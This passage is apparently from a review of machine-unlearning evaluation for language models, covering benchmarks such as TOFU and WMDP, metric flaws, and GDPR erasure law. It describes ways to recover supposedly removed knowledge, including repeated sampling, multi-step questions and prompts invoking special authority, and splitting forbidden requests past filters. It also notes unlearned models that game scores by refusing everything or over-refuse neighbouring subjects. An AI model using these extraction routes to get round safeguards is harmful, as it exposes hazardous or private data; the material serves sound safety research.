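A score of zero could reflect resistance to fine-tuning instead of removal. According to the comment thread on Deeb and Roger's work, such resistance would make their test much harder to apply. It would help to add a second reference model that never learned the facts but has been through the same unlearning procedure. If this model learns new facts on the subject more slowly than the untreated reference model, the procedure makes models harder to teach, and a low score for the unlearned model is weak evidence of removal.

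Scattering invented facts through pretraining text, as the reader suggested, would make both references possible. Researchers could train pairs of small models that differ only in whether those facts were included, apply each unlearning method to both models, and retrain both on half of the facts. They could also remove the direction that unlearning had added, as Shone and Dunlap did, and check whether answers appear in the model that learned the facts but not in its partner. If both models did equally badly on the other half of the facts, and the method had not made either harder to train, it would have removed the facts as far as these tests can show. If the model that learned the facts still did better, the method would have hidden them, even if that model scored low before retraining.

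## Whether benchmarks measure forgetting

Low test scores are the usual evidence that a model has forgotten something, but a model can score badly and still retain the knowledge. Many of those scores come from four benchmarks (TOFU, MUSE, RWKU and WMDP), which support quite different claims.

### What the four benchmarks contain

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | How it scores forgetting | Comparison with a retrained model |
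|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 fictitious authors | How strongly the model prefers correct answers to wrong ones | Yes |
| MUSE | News articles or books | Word overlap with the original text and with correct answers, plus membership tests | Only for the membership tests |
| RWKU | Everything about certain famous people | Fill-in-the-blank and ordinary questions, membership tests, adversarial questions | No |
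| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Accuracy on 3,668 multiple-choice questions | No |

Only TOFU and part of MUSE can support a claim of retrain equivalence, because that claim requires a retrained model for comparison. MUSE's tests for memorised text and knowledge treat a lower score as better. But Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model would still share some words with the correct answers, so the lowest score isn't the right target. RWKU can show that suppression holds up against many kinds of question. WMDP supports a narrower claim, that a model is bad at answering multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects.

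TOFU loses its advantage when researchers don't compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. Yoon and colleagues cite later papers that omitted this comparison and judged forgetting by whether the model still reproduced the answer. A model can pass that test by refusing every question. TOFU is also easier than a real deletion request because it gives researchers the exact forget and retain sets. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that finding those sets is a major problem in itself.

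Benchmarks also measure how well the model keeps what it should. TOFU's "model utility" is the harmonic mean of nine scores: the probability of the correct answer, word overlap and preference for the correct answer, each measured on retained authors, real authors and general facts. A single low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30.

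A fixed set of questions can miss damage to knowledge it doesn't cover. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) generated new questions to search for harmless knowledge that unlearning had destroyed. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of these questions, which the original model could answer. An ordinary user would presumably meet far fewer failures, since the search was designed to find them, but standard benchmarks had not revealed the problem.

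### How TOFU calculates forget quality

TOFU's main score, forget quality, starts from a "truth ratio" for each question about a forgotten author. One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction. GPT-4 rewrote that answer in other words, because a model may favour the exact sentence it trained on, and also wrote five false versions, such as one that names romance. The truth ratio is

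R = average over the false answers of P(false)^(1/length) / P(reworded correct)^(1/length)

where P is the probability the model gives to the whole answer and length is its number of tokens. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers don't suffer for their length. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.001 gets 0.001^(1/10), or about 0.5. If the false answers average 0.2, the truth ratio is 0.4. A model that never read the biography has less reason to prefer the correct answer, so its ratio should usually be higher.

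The tester calculates this ratio for every forgotten question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two sets of ratios. For every number x, it calculates the share of each model's ratios that are at or below x, and it finds the largest gap between the two shares. The forget quality is the test's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. By convention, a value below 0.05 means that the models differ.

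A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. If 70% of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.5 but only 40% of the retrained model's are, the gap at that point is 0.3. If that is the largest gap, forget quality is 0.054 with the 40 questions about two authors, which just passes, but about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ with the 400 questions about 20 authors.

Because forget quality is a p-value, a larger test can make a method look worse even as it comes closer to the retrained model. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested ICUL, which leaves the weights alone and places examples before each question. Its forget quality fell from 0.405 with two authors to forget to 0.006 with 20, which they describe as a collapse. But working backwards from the p-values gives a largest gap of 0.20 with two authors and only about 0.12 with 20. ICUL's ratios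 had moved closer to the retrained model's, and its score fell because the test was ten times larger. NPO's scores in the same experiment, 0.919 and 0.942, look alike but correspond to gaps of 0.125 and about 0.04.

A high forget quality therefore means that the test found no clear difference between two collections of ratios. With two authors, that is weak evidence that the models are alike. Even with 20, three kinds of difference can escape it:

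- The ratio ignores how probable the answers are in absolute terms. Values of 0.2 and 0.5 give the same ratio as 0.002 and 0.005, so a model that writes gibberish can do well. With the larger forget sets, the models to which Maini and colleagues gave high forget quality had become unusable.
- The test pools all the questions. One remembered fact among 40 can change the gap by at most 0.025, which hardly affects the result, but that fact might be someone's address.
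- The result depends on the particular answers GPT-4 wrote. Cho and colleagues' FADE score avoids this by using the models' own answers.

Using a single retrained model adds further uncertainty. Maini and colleagues chose the truth ratio partly because raw probabilities vary between training runs, as they did in Cho and colleagues' experiment. Ratios probably vary less, but measuring how much less requires several retrained models.

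### Testing the metrics themselves

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested the metrics themselves in *OpenUnlearning*. Their framework combines TOFU, MUSE and WMDP with 16 evaluations and, in the version published at NeurIPS 2025, 13 unlearning methods. They also released more than 450 models and used some of them, all based on a one-billion-parameter Llama, to compare 12 metrics on the 20-author version of TOFU.

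A faithful metric gives higher scores to models that have the knowledge than to models that don't. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the forgotten biographies in various formats and another 30 on similar material without those facts. Faithfulness is the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores higher than one from the second, so it is 0.5 for a useless metric and 1 for a perfect one.

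A robust metric doesn't approve a model whose knowledge comes back easily. To measure this, they took about 400 unlearned models and, for each metric, kept those that the metric judged to have forgotten and that had lost no more than 20% of their general performance. They then made two changes. One was compression, which stores each weight in only four bits and can't add any knowledge. Robustness to it is

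Q = min(score before / score after, 1)

so a metric that rises from 0.1 to 0.2 gets 0.5. The other change was further training on the forgotten biographies, which they also gave to a retrained model. Here robustness is

R = min(rise in the retrained model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score, 1)

If the retrained model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, the metric gets 0.5, because it had approved a model with a head start. These are the results for six of the 12 metrics:

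| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to compression | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership test (MinK++) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

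The other six were the probability of the original answer, two more versions of word overlap and three more membership tests. Their overall scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.72.

Extraction Strength did best. It measures how much of the original answer the tester has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its Extraction Strength is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. The metric detects text that the model wouldn't produce from the question alone but can still finish. But many of the models that passed relearned faster than the retrained model.

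The truth ratio was the most faithful metric but among the worst at predicting relearning. Dorna and colleagues tested a slightly different version of the ratio, rather than the p-value that TOFU derives from it. Three of the four membership tests had a faithfulness of 0.92 or 0.93, but compressing the model was often enough to reverse their results, with robustness scores between 0.48 and 0.56. MUSE's privacy score relies on such a test.

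Metrics may achieve high faithfulness more easily here than in practice. None of the 60 models in that part of the experiment had undergone unlearning, so any knowledge they had was not hidden. A metric can separate these models well and still miss knowledge that a model computes and then suppresses. The relearning test partly addresses this weakness, but only for TOFU's invented authors and one small model.

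Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods by combining scores for forgetting, privacy and general performance. SimNPO came first with 0.53, just ahead of RMU with 0.52. The retrained model, which by definition has nothing left to forget, scored only 0.58. It got 0.31 for forgetting, because that score keeps rising as a model's knowledge of the answers falls. Gradient ascent with a retain loss got 0.97 for forgetting, but it lost heavily on privacy for moving so far from the retrained model, and it finished last. Dorna and colleagues warn that other ways of combining the scores give very different rankings.

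### High forget quality and recovered facts

Gupta and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested whether repeated questioning can extract the forgotten facts from a model with good forget quality. Microsoft Research publicised the work in a blog post on November 30, 2026. The researchers made a three-billion-parameter Llama forget two TOFU authors with four methods: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which lowers the probability of the forgotten answer while training the model to give plausible alternatives. Another language model then asked each of the 40 questions in eight ways and revised the attempts that failed. A third model compared every reply with the correct answer and scored its leakage from 0 to 1. The researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a disclosure.

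| Model | Forget quality | Attempts that disclosed the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

If the results are taken at face value, NPO prevented about one disclosure in six and RMU about one in 27. SimNPO's forget quality was almost perfect, yet attempts to extract the facts still succeeded three-quarters of the time. Disclosure rates depended heavily on the form of the question. Multiple-choice versions succeeded in 45–70% of attempts, and versions that invoked some special authority succeeded in 82.5–90%. Plain translations into seven other languages produced disclosures only 2.95% of the time, but Gupta and colleagues measured disclosure differently there, by word overlap.

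The figures for the adaptive tests are probably too high. One of the researchers checked ten replies without seeing the automatic scores and agreed with the automatic decision on seven. Two of the three disagreements were false alarms. In one, the model replaced a florist and a game developer with an architect and a journalist, but the reply still got a leakage score of 0.739. The sample is too small to estimate the error rate, but the cause may be general. Leakage scores correlated strongly with word overlap (0.92), and answers about TOFU authors share a lot of wording even when the facts are wrong.

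Some correct answers also reveal very little. One counted disclosure was that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is male, which anyone could guess from his name. His birthplace, Kuwait City, which SimNPO's model gave word for word, can be guessed the same way. Such guesses probably don't explain most of the disclosures, because the four methods would then tend to fail on the same questions, and the correlations between their leakage scores ranged only from −0.02 to 0.29.

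The comparison lacks a retrained model facing the same questions. The share of hidden knowledge, as calculated earlier for relearning tests, depends heavily on how often that model would "disclose" the facts. If it did so in 40% of attempts, NPO would have left (72.8 − 40)/(87.5 − 40), or 69%, of the excess in place. If the retrained model's rate were 70%, the same calculation would give 16%. The experiment does show that forget quality can't predict what a persistent user will get out of a model, because SimNPO had a near-perfect score and RMU a much lower one, but their disclosure rates were only ten points apart.

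### Many answers to the same question

Most benchmarks take a single answer in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Deployed chatbots usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so someone who asks again may get a different answer. If each answer has a 2% chance of disclosing a fact, the chance of at least one disclosure in 100 independent answers is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

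Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this idea into a measure. Each answer gets a score S from 0 to 1 for how much it reveals, and

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. If the score is simply yes or no, leak@k is the probability of at least one disclosure. To estimate it more reliably than with a single batch of k, they draw 200 answers per question and average over every possible selection of k. If 4 of the 200 answers disclose the fact, then for k = 10 the estimate is

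1 − C(196, 10)/C(200, 10) ≈ 0.19

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

They applied this to a one-billion-parameter Llama that had to forget 20 TOFU authors. A separate model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. With unrestricted sampling, leak@k was as follows:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
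| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Disclosure rises with repetition for every model, but more slowly than the simple calculation predicts. If NPO's model had a 20.6% chance of disclosing any given fact in each answer, at least one of 16 answers would disclose it in 97.5% of cases, compared with the measured 55.8%. The model evidently discloses some facts often and others hardly ever. An average of 2% could even mean that a model always discloses 2% of the facts and never the rest, in which case asking again would make no difference.

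The retrained model's results change how the others should be interpreted. It never read the forgotten biographies, yet it gives the correct answer within 128 attempts 62% of the time. In a test on MUSE's news articles, one question asked for the new number of bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. The answer, 669, is easy to guess because it is close to 666, and a model that hadn't trained on the article produced it within 64 attempts.

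Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. This conclusion is too strong for BLUR-NPO, a variant that prioritizes forgetting over retention, because it discloses less than the retrained model at every number of sampled answers. For NPO, disclosure in excess of the retrained model's is 31% of the original model's excess with one answer and 47% with 128, so a single answer understates how much knowledge remains.

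The paper's own method, RULE, collects the model's most revealing answers after each round of unlearning and adds them to the forget set for the next. It nearly eliminates disclosure and slightly improves performance on retained authors. For a company that wants its chatbot never to give out a fact, this is the best result in the table. But the model gives the right answer fifteen times less often than a model retrained without the data, so it doesn't match the retrained model's behavior.

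Leakage also depends on the settings that control randomness. Top-p sampling restricts each choice to the most probable tokens that together reach a given share of the probability. With top-p set to 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed almost constant as the number of samples, k, grew, even at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. Without the top-p limit, leakage rose even at a low temperature. A company that fixes these settings can therefore reduce leaks from repeated sampling without changing the weights, but anyone who has the weights can choose their own settings.

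### Multiple choice and open answers

A model is scored as ignorant on WMDP if it picks the wrong letter. Shone and Dunlap compared letters with answer texts and showed that such scores can be a poor guide to what a model still computes. Reisizadeh and colleagues found related problems when they let models answer freely. Because a model can choose the wrong option and still reveal hazardous knowledge in its explanation, they tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions with both multiple-choice and free-form answers, after unlearning with RMU and with NPO.

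The model unlearned with NPO picked the correct letter 26% of the time, about chance, no matter how many samples were drawn. Given a fifth option that apologized for not knowing, it chose that option more than 90% of the time. Its free-form answers were gibberish. Judged by its multiple-choice score, the model seemed to have lost its knowledge of the subject, but it had largely lost the ability to respond to questions about it. The model unlearned with RMU revealed almost nothing in free-form answers sampled with little randomness, but progressively more as further answers were drawn with high randomness.

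Repeated sampling needs particular care with multiple choice, because random guessing among four options has a 90% chance of hitting the right one within eight attempts. RMU's multiple-choice score rose with the number of attempts, but this alone doesn't show that the model retained any knowledge. Open answers avoid most of this problem, since a technical explanation is hard to guess by chance. However, they require a judge, and Gupta and colleagues' audit shows that judges make mistakes.

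### Requirements for a better benchmark

A benchmark for forgetting should start with known training data. Researchers could then count how often each fact appears and check whether the retained text also contains it. WMDP and RWKU use existing models whose training data testers generally can't search, so if a model still answers correctly after unlearning, the answer may come from a document outside the forget set.

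A benchmark needs several reference models retrained without the forget data, because retraining gives varying results. Researchers should set an acceptable difference in advance and require evidence that the unlearned model differs from the references by no more than that. Under the forget quality metric, however, a method passes unless the test finds a difference, so small tests are easier to pass.

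Benchmarks should score each fact by its worst case, with the same number of attempts on the original, unlearned and reference models. An average can hide the one answer that matters to the person who asked for deletion, and without a reference model, lucky guesses can be mistaken for memories. If the test includes further training, the training facts must give no clues to the facts being tested. Benchmarks should also include more than one task, because Feng and colleagues found that results vary considerably between tasks.

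A benchmark should state what access the tester has, including who controls the sampling settings. For claims about the weights, testers should also examine the model's internal representations. Yoon and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Goel and colleagues that found seemingly forgotten information there. Such an audit can separate the original model's information about the forgotten data into what the unlearned model retains and what it has lost. Testers should also compare the retained information with the retrained reference model, because that model's representations may contain some of it too.

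Hubble, a suite of open language models from 2025, supplies the two most expensive parts of a test of forgetting: a reference model that never saw the material, and a model that learned it during pretraining rather than in the brief fine-tuning that TOFU uses. Its eight core models form four pairs, one for each combination of 1 or 8 billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion training tokens. In each pair, one model trained on ordinary text and the other on the same text with added passages, including book extracts, biographies and test questions. The model without the additions shows how the other should behave after forgetting all of them. Six further models received the additions at different stages of training, which would let researchers test whether the time since a model saw a passage affects how well a method removes it.

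The suite also has gaps. It has only one reference model per configuration, so it can't show how much retrained models differ by chance. A request to forget only some of the added passages would need a new reference model trained on the others. The additions are separate pieces of text, so they represent a deleted biography much better than a subject scattered across many texts, such as virology. Researchers would also have to add their own procedures for worst-case scoring and levels of access.

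Researchers could use the 8-billion-parameter pairs to test whether current scores measure forgetting. They would apply a range of unlearning methods and record forget quality, Extraction Strength and the other usual scores before measuring how much more information they could recover from each model than from its reference through repeated questioning, fine-tuning and inspection of representations. If a score predicted this excess for methods and facts not used to choose it, it would be a sound measure of forgetting at that level of access. If it predicted only the results of repeated questioning, researchers should report it as a measure of disclosure.

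## Where the knowledge to be removed ends

Even with perfect reference models, somebody has to decide what a model should forget, and few facts are independent of others. Suppose a model must forget that Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross, but retains the facts that Wyatt's mother is Camila Flores and that Camila's husband is Xavier. Anyone who gets those two facts from the model can infer who Wyatt's father probably is, and so can the model itself.

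Retrain equivalence permits this, but someone who wanted the connection kept secret would object.

### Removing every route to a fact

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented the Ross family to test a stricter goal that they call deep unlearning. Let K be the facts a model knows, U the facts that unlearning removes, and Ω(K \ U) everything that follows from the remaining facts by a fixed list of rules. The model has deeply unlearned a fact k if

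k ∉ Ω(K \ U)

meaning that k is neither among the remaining facts nor deducible from them.

To forget that Xavier is Wyatt's father, the model has to lose at least one fact from each route to that conclusion, but not every related fact. The route through Wyatt's mother, Camila, breaks if the model forgets either who she is or whom she married. If the model also knows that Wyatt has a sister and that her father is Xavier, it has to forget one of those facts too. It also has to forget the reversed fact, that Xavier's child is Wyatt. That makes four facts, counting the target. But if Camila's marriage is one of the facts removed, the model may still be able to deduce it from the fact that Xavier's wife is Camila, which then has to be removed as well. In Wu and colleagues' data, forgetting one relationship can mean removing more than ten facts.

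Researchers fine-tuned four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details of 100 invented people, then tried to make them forget 55 of the relationships, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little other damage. Deep unlearning also requires removing enough related facts that the target can't be deduced from the rest, and no method could remove 80% of the necessary facts while keeping 80% of the others. The best result, with gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, kept 77%, so the model lost roughly 160 of the other 700 or so facts in forgetting one. Even removing 80% of the necessary facts isn't really success, because the target can still be deduced if a single chain of facts leading to it remains intact.

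Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried something similar on larger models, using facts from the Harry Potter novels. For each of 100 facts, a program searched the original model for chains of other facts that support it. For example, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley have the same father supports the fact that they are siblings. The researchers then compared three forget sets: the target facts alone, the targets with every fact in their chains, and the targets with a "minimum cut", the selection with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain found.

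The cost of removing a fact is the model's confidence in it. If one chain consists of facts with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and another of 0.8 and 0.7, the cut removes the 0.6 and the 0.7 at a cost of 1.3. Removing all four would cost 3.0. These are the results for NPO with a retain loss:

| Model | Forget set | Weakening of the chains (1 = all broken) | Nearby questions answered as before |
|---|---|---|---|
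| Gemma 4 31B | Targets alone | 0.39 | 93% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Entire chains | 1.00 | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets alone | 0.56 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Entire chains | 0.95 | 61% |

On Qwen, the minimum cut gets most of the benefit with a modest loss. Neither option works well on Gemma, where breaking all the chains changes four-fifths of the answers to nearby questions and the minimum cut leaves many chains usable.

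A cut also misses any chain that the search didn't find. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, compared with 2,794 in a map of relationships drawn from the books. On Qwen, the average weakening fell from 0.99 to 0.73 when the number of targets rose from 50 to 200. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop partly to missed chains. Their score covers only the supporting facts and doesn't measure whether the model can still deduce the target.

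*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that even related facts a model holds with low confidence can substantially undermine unlearning. For example, if an answer has a probability of 10% and three independent clues each multiply its odds by four, the odds rise from 1:9 to 64:9, a probability of 88%. One clue alone would raise the probability only to 31%. In the study, a strong language model made the inferences from facts extracted from the unlearned model, so the result shows what a capable reader could infer, which may be more than the unlearned model would infer by itself.

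### Questions in several steps

In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether treated models make such connections themselves. Their program queries the original model about a person, such as Stephen King, and breaks the reply into simple facts. It then queries the model about the books and characters in that reply, repeating the process until it has mapped what the model knows. This takes 228 to 1,942 queries per person, and no human has to write the questions.

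The program uses the map to generate questions that take an increasing number of steps to answer. A one-step question is "Who wrote *The Shining*?" A two-step question is "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?", where the model has to identify the book before naming the author. The program can also replace a name in the middle of the chain with an alias.

Shah and colleagues applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, with the famous people of the RWKU benchmark as targets. On average, accuracy changed as follows:

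| Steps in the question | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Share of accuracy remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.6% | 20.1% | 20% |
| Two | 97.2% | 27.0% | 28% |
| Three | 84.1% | 33.9% | 40% |

Aliases added another 2.4 percentage points to the two-step result, while asking the model to work step by step made almost no difference. The methods removed too little of the target knowledge, but they also removed facts the model was supposed to keep. Accuracy on those facts, which were one step away from the target, fell from 98.9% to 61.7%.

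There was no retrained model for comparison, so some of the correct answers may be guesses. Longer questions might also contain more clues, but the original model did worse on them, so clues probably don't explain the whole pattern.

Shah and colleagues looked for an explanation using PatchScopes, which translates a model's activations into words. When the original model answered a one-step question, the author's name mostly appeared in the middle layers. When it answered a two-step question, the book appeared in layers 1 to 11 and the author only in layers 12 to 32. If unlearning mainly disrupts the lookup in the middle layers, a later lookup could survive.

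This is plausible, but Shah and colleagues made these measurements on the model before unlearning, and they call the result only a "candidate explanation". The measurements show that the model can use different pathways for the two kinds of question, but not that unlearning left one of them intact. A simpler possibility is that the methods suppress answers to the kinds of question used in unlearning and generalise poorly to others. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the measurements on models after unlearning, then copying late-layer activations from the original model into the unlearned one to see which answers return.

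### Material that belongs on both sides

The boundaries of a document are also unclear. Jia and colleagues found that scores on the forget set and on related text could conflict, and that how often they did depended heavily on the material. The scores disagreed in 38 of 42 comparisons for a fantasy novel, 22 of 42 for biology text and 17 of 42 for toxic comments. In seven of the biology cases, the related text looked better forgotten than the forget set itself.

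In an earlier experiment, they trained a model on 12 novels and on fan fiction based on them, then made it forget one novel. A membership test tended to classify that novel's fan fiction as remembered, especially sentences that the model represented very differently from those in the novel. The test may have been right, because the model had also trained on the fan fiction and the forget set contained only the novel. Jia and colleagues consider the result a failure of the test, but it is one only if the goal was to remove everything derived from the novel, which is the goal they have in mind for copyright and safety.

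*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Botox, a migraine treatment whose active ingredient is a toxin that could be used as a weapon. It's unclear whether a model that has unlearned biological weapons should still be able to answer whether Botox suits a patient with migraines. The usual benchmarks avoid such cases by keeping the forget and retain questions far apart in subject.

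In one test in *BLUR*, a question about Harry Potter, which the model is meant to forget, comes just before one about an unrelated fantasy series. After gradient ascent, the overlap with the original model's answer to the second question was 0.31 when the model received that question alone and 0.14 when it received both. Hu and colleagues don't report the original model's score on the combined questions, so part of the drop may come from having to answer two questions at once.

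Another test avoids that problem. It takes a multiple-choice question on an ordinary subject, such as abstract algebra, and replaces one wrong option with a term common in the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO models scored about as well as before, but the accuracy of RMU models fell from 61% to 50%. A single word from the forbidden subject can disrupt an unrelated answer, which fits the topic detectors Shone and Dunlap found inside treated models.

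Relearning also shows that the boundary is gradual. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter material, the overlap with the original model's answers was 0.29. Further training on text about Harry that didn't contain the answers raised it to 0.49, and training on general text about wizards and magic raised it to 0.35. Training on meaningless Latin filler left it at 0.29.

### Dangerous abilities from harmless parts

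A developer who wants a model to forget who someone's father is can at least list the family relationships that reveal the answer, but there may be no such list for a dangerous capability. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. A model that has forgotten how to attack a kind of software may still retain knowledge of programming, networks and how that software works, and might reconstruct the attack from it. If unlearning removes one method of making a hazardous substance, the model might derive another, possibly one that is harder to detect.

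Removing all the parts would make the model useless for ordinary programming or chemistry. This is the family problem again, except that nobody has a complete set of rules for what follows from what. Barez and colleagues make this argument but don't measure how often models rebuild a capability. The problem is presumably less serious for weak models, which may have all the parts and still be unable to combine them. Unlearning would then become less effective as models reason better, even if it removed the same facts.

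The same knowledge also helps people prevent harm. Security staff, for example, need detailed information about vulnerabilities to repair them. Whether the information is dangerous depends on who has it, but a single set of weights makes it available to every user unless there is some form of access control, such as the removable modules described earlier.

Barez and colleagues' third concern is that a model may need the removed knowledge to recognise danger itself. A model that no longer understands security flaws might miss them in a user's program or put them into code it writes. It might also fail to recognise a dangerous request. Rathi and Radford's results are somewhat reassuring about requests, because their models learned to refuse medical questions despite never having seen medical terms. But it is much easier to recognise a medical question than unsafe code that looks harmless.

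### Knowledge that returns through the context

A model that can't rebuild missing knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did with biology abstracts. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that unlearning therefore fails as a way of controlling what a model does, however well it removes knowledge.

Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a model that must not reason about tigers. It has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, and that a tiger is a big, striped cat. Suppose a perfect unlearning method removes the concept of a tiger. The model keeps the concept of a cat, and it keeps "big" and "striped" because it needs them for zebras. A user can therefore describe a tiger in a sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again. A model that had never encountered tigers would be no safer. Shumailov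 and colleagues accept that unlearning can control what a model learns in training, but they conclude that developers also need to filter its inputs and outputs.

Those filters also have limits. Whether a passage is dangerous depends on its context, and a user can split a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless. Users can also learn from a refusal which idea was worth pursuing.

The tiger example makes the user's part look easier than it often is. Someone who can define a tiger already knows what the model has forgotten. A person who lacks a piece of specialist knowledge may not know what to look for, though a model with web search may find it for them. (Shumailov and colleagues exclude privacy from their argument, and rightly so. A person who supplies someone's address to a chatbot hasn't learned it from the chatbot.)

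### What a higher error rate is worth

A defender of unlearning can accept most of this and still argue that making a capability less reliable reduces harm. Suppose a project needs correct answers to five questions, each as hard as Shah and colleagues' three-step questions. If errors are independent, the original model gets all five right with a probability of 0.841⁵, or 42%. A model with the treated models' average accuracy does so with a probability of 0.339⁵, or 0.4%. Partial forgetting could ruin a long project even if the model still answers a third of the individual questions correctly.

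The calculation changes if the user can recognise a wrong answer and try again. With independent attempts, each correct answer takes about three tries instead of 1.2, which slows the user down but is unlikely to stop them. So unlearning may protect well against a beginner who can't tell good advice from bad, but poorly against an expert or when the model can test its own work. It may also protect less in software, where running a program often exposes a mistake within seconds, than in laboratory work, where errors can be slow and expensive to find.

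This is a good reply to the claim that unlearning is useless because some knowledge always remains. It doesn't show that the capability is gone, and it has to be weighed against the damage to neighbouring knowledge, which raises error rates for legitimate users too.

### Measuring help instead of exam scores

A multiple-choice exam such as WMDP measures none of these quantities. Barez and colleagues want evaluations to test whether a model can rebuild a capability indirectly and whether its remaining knowledge can combine into something harmful. Testing this requires complete tasks in which the model can reason at length, search for documents and run code, because a determined user would work that way.

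What matters most is how much the model helps. Let N be the share of people who complete a task with ordinary tools but no language model, O the share who complete it with the original model's help, and T the share with the treated model's. The fraction of the help that remains is

(T − N) / (O − N)

If 20% of participants succeed without a model, 50% with the original model and 44% with the treated one, the treated model still provides 80% of the original's help (24 of 30 percentage points), even if its exam score has fallen to chance. The benchmark should report results for beginners and experts separately, because errors affect them very differently, and record how much time and money each group spent.

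The other half of the benchmark would measure what legitimate users lose. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (Zhong, Liu and Zhu, 2026) treats refusals on neighbouring subjects as a problem separate from a decline in general ability. For example, a model that has forgotten Harry Potter may also refuse questions about *Fantastic Beasts*. Counting refusals misses confident wrong answers, so the test should also include real work close to the boundary, such as a doctor's question about a toxin used as a medicine or a security engineer's search for flaws in a program.

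Researchers could extend the earlier comparison of filtered and unfiltered models, with and without search, to include models that have undergone unlearning and human users. Most of this work could use a harmless specialist subject, as long as applying it takes several steps and it shares much of its content with neighbouring fields. If beginners got much less help from a model after unlearning, even with tools, and specialists in neighbouring fields lost little, unlearning would be worth using despite the lack of a clear boundary. If tools restored most of the help, developers would do better to control who can use the model and what it can access.

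## What data protection and copyright law ask for

Developers who want a model to forget a dangerous subject can decide what counts as part of it, but when someone demands the erasure of their data or objects to the copying of their work, the law is supposed to determine what must be removed. Legislators wrote Europe's main privacy and copyright rules before anyone had to decide whether a model's weights can contain a person's address or a song. Regulators and courts are now working on that question and disagree about the answer.

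### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have an organisation erase personal data about them. The right applies only on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, the person withdraws consent, or the organisation used the data unlawfully. Exceptions include freedom of expression, legal obligations and some research. The organisation must normally tell the person what it has done within a month of the request, or within three months if requests are complex or numerous.

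Article 17 of the GDPR doesn't mention models. Unlearning researchers often assume that it covers any model trained on the data to be erased, but Bogen and colleagues point out that this is still debated. Much depends on whether the weights contain personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's national privacy regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Its weights can contain that data in mathematical form, even if nobody can identify a separate record. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant risk of someone extracting their data directly from the model or obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident.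 Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

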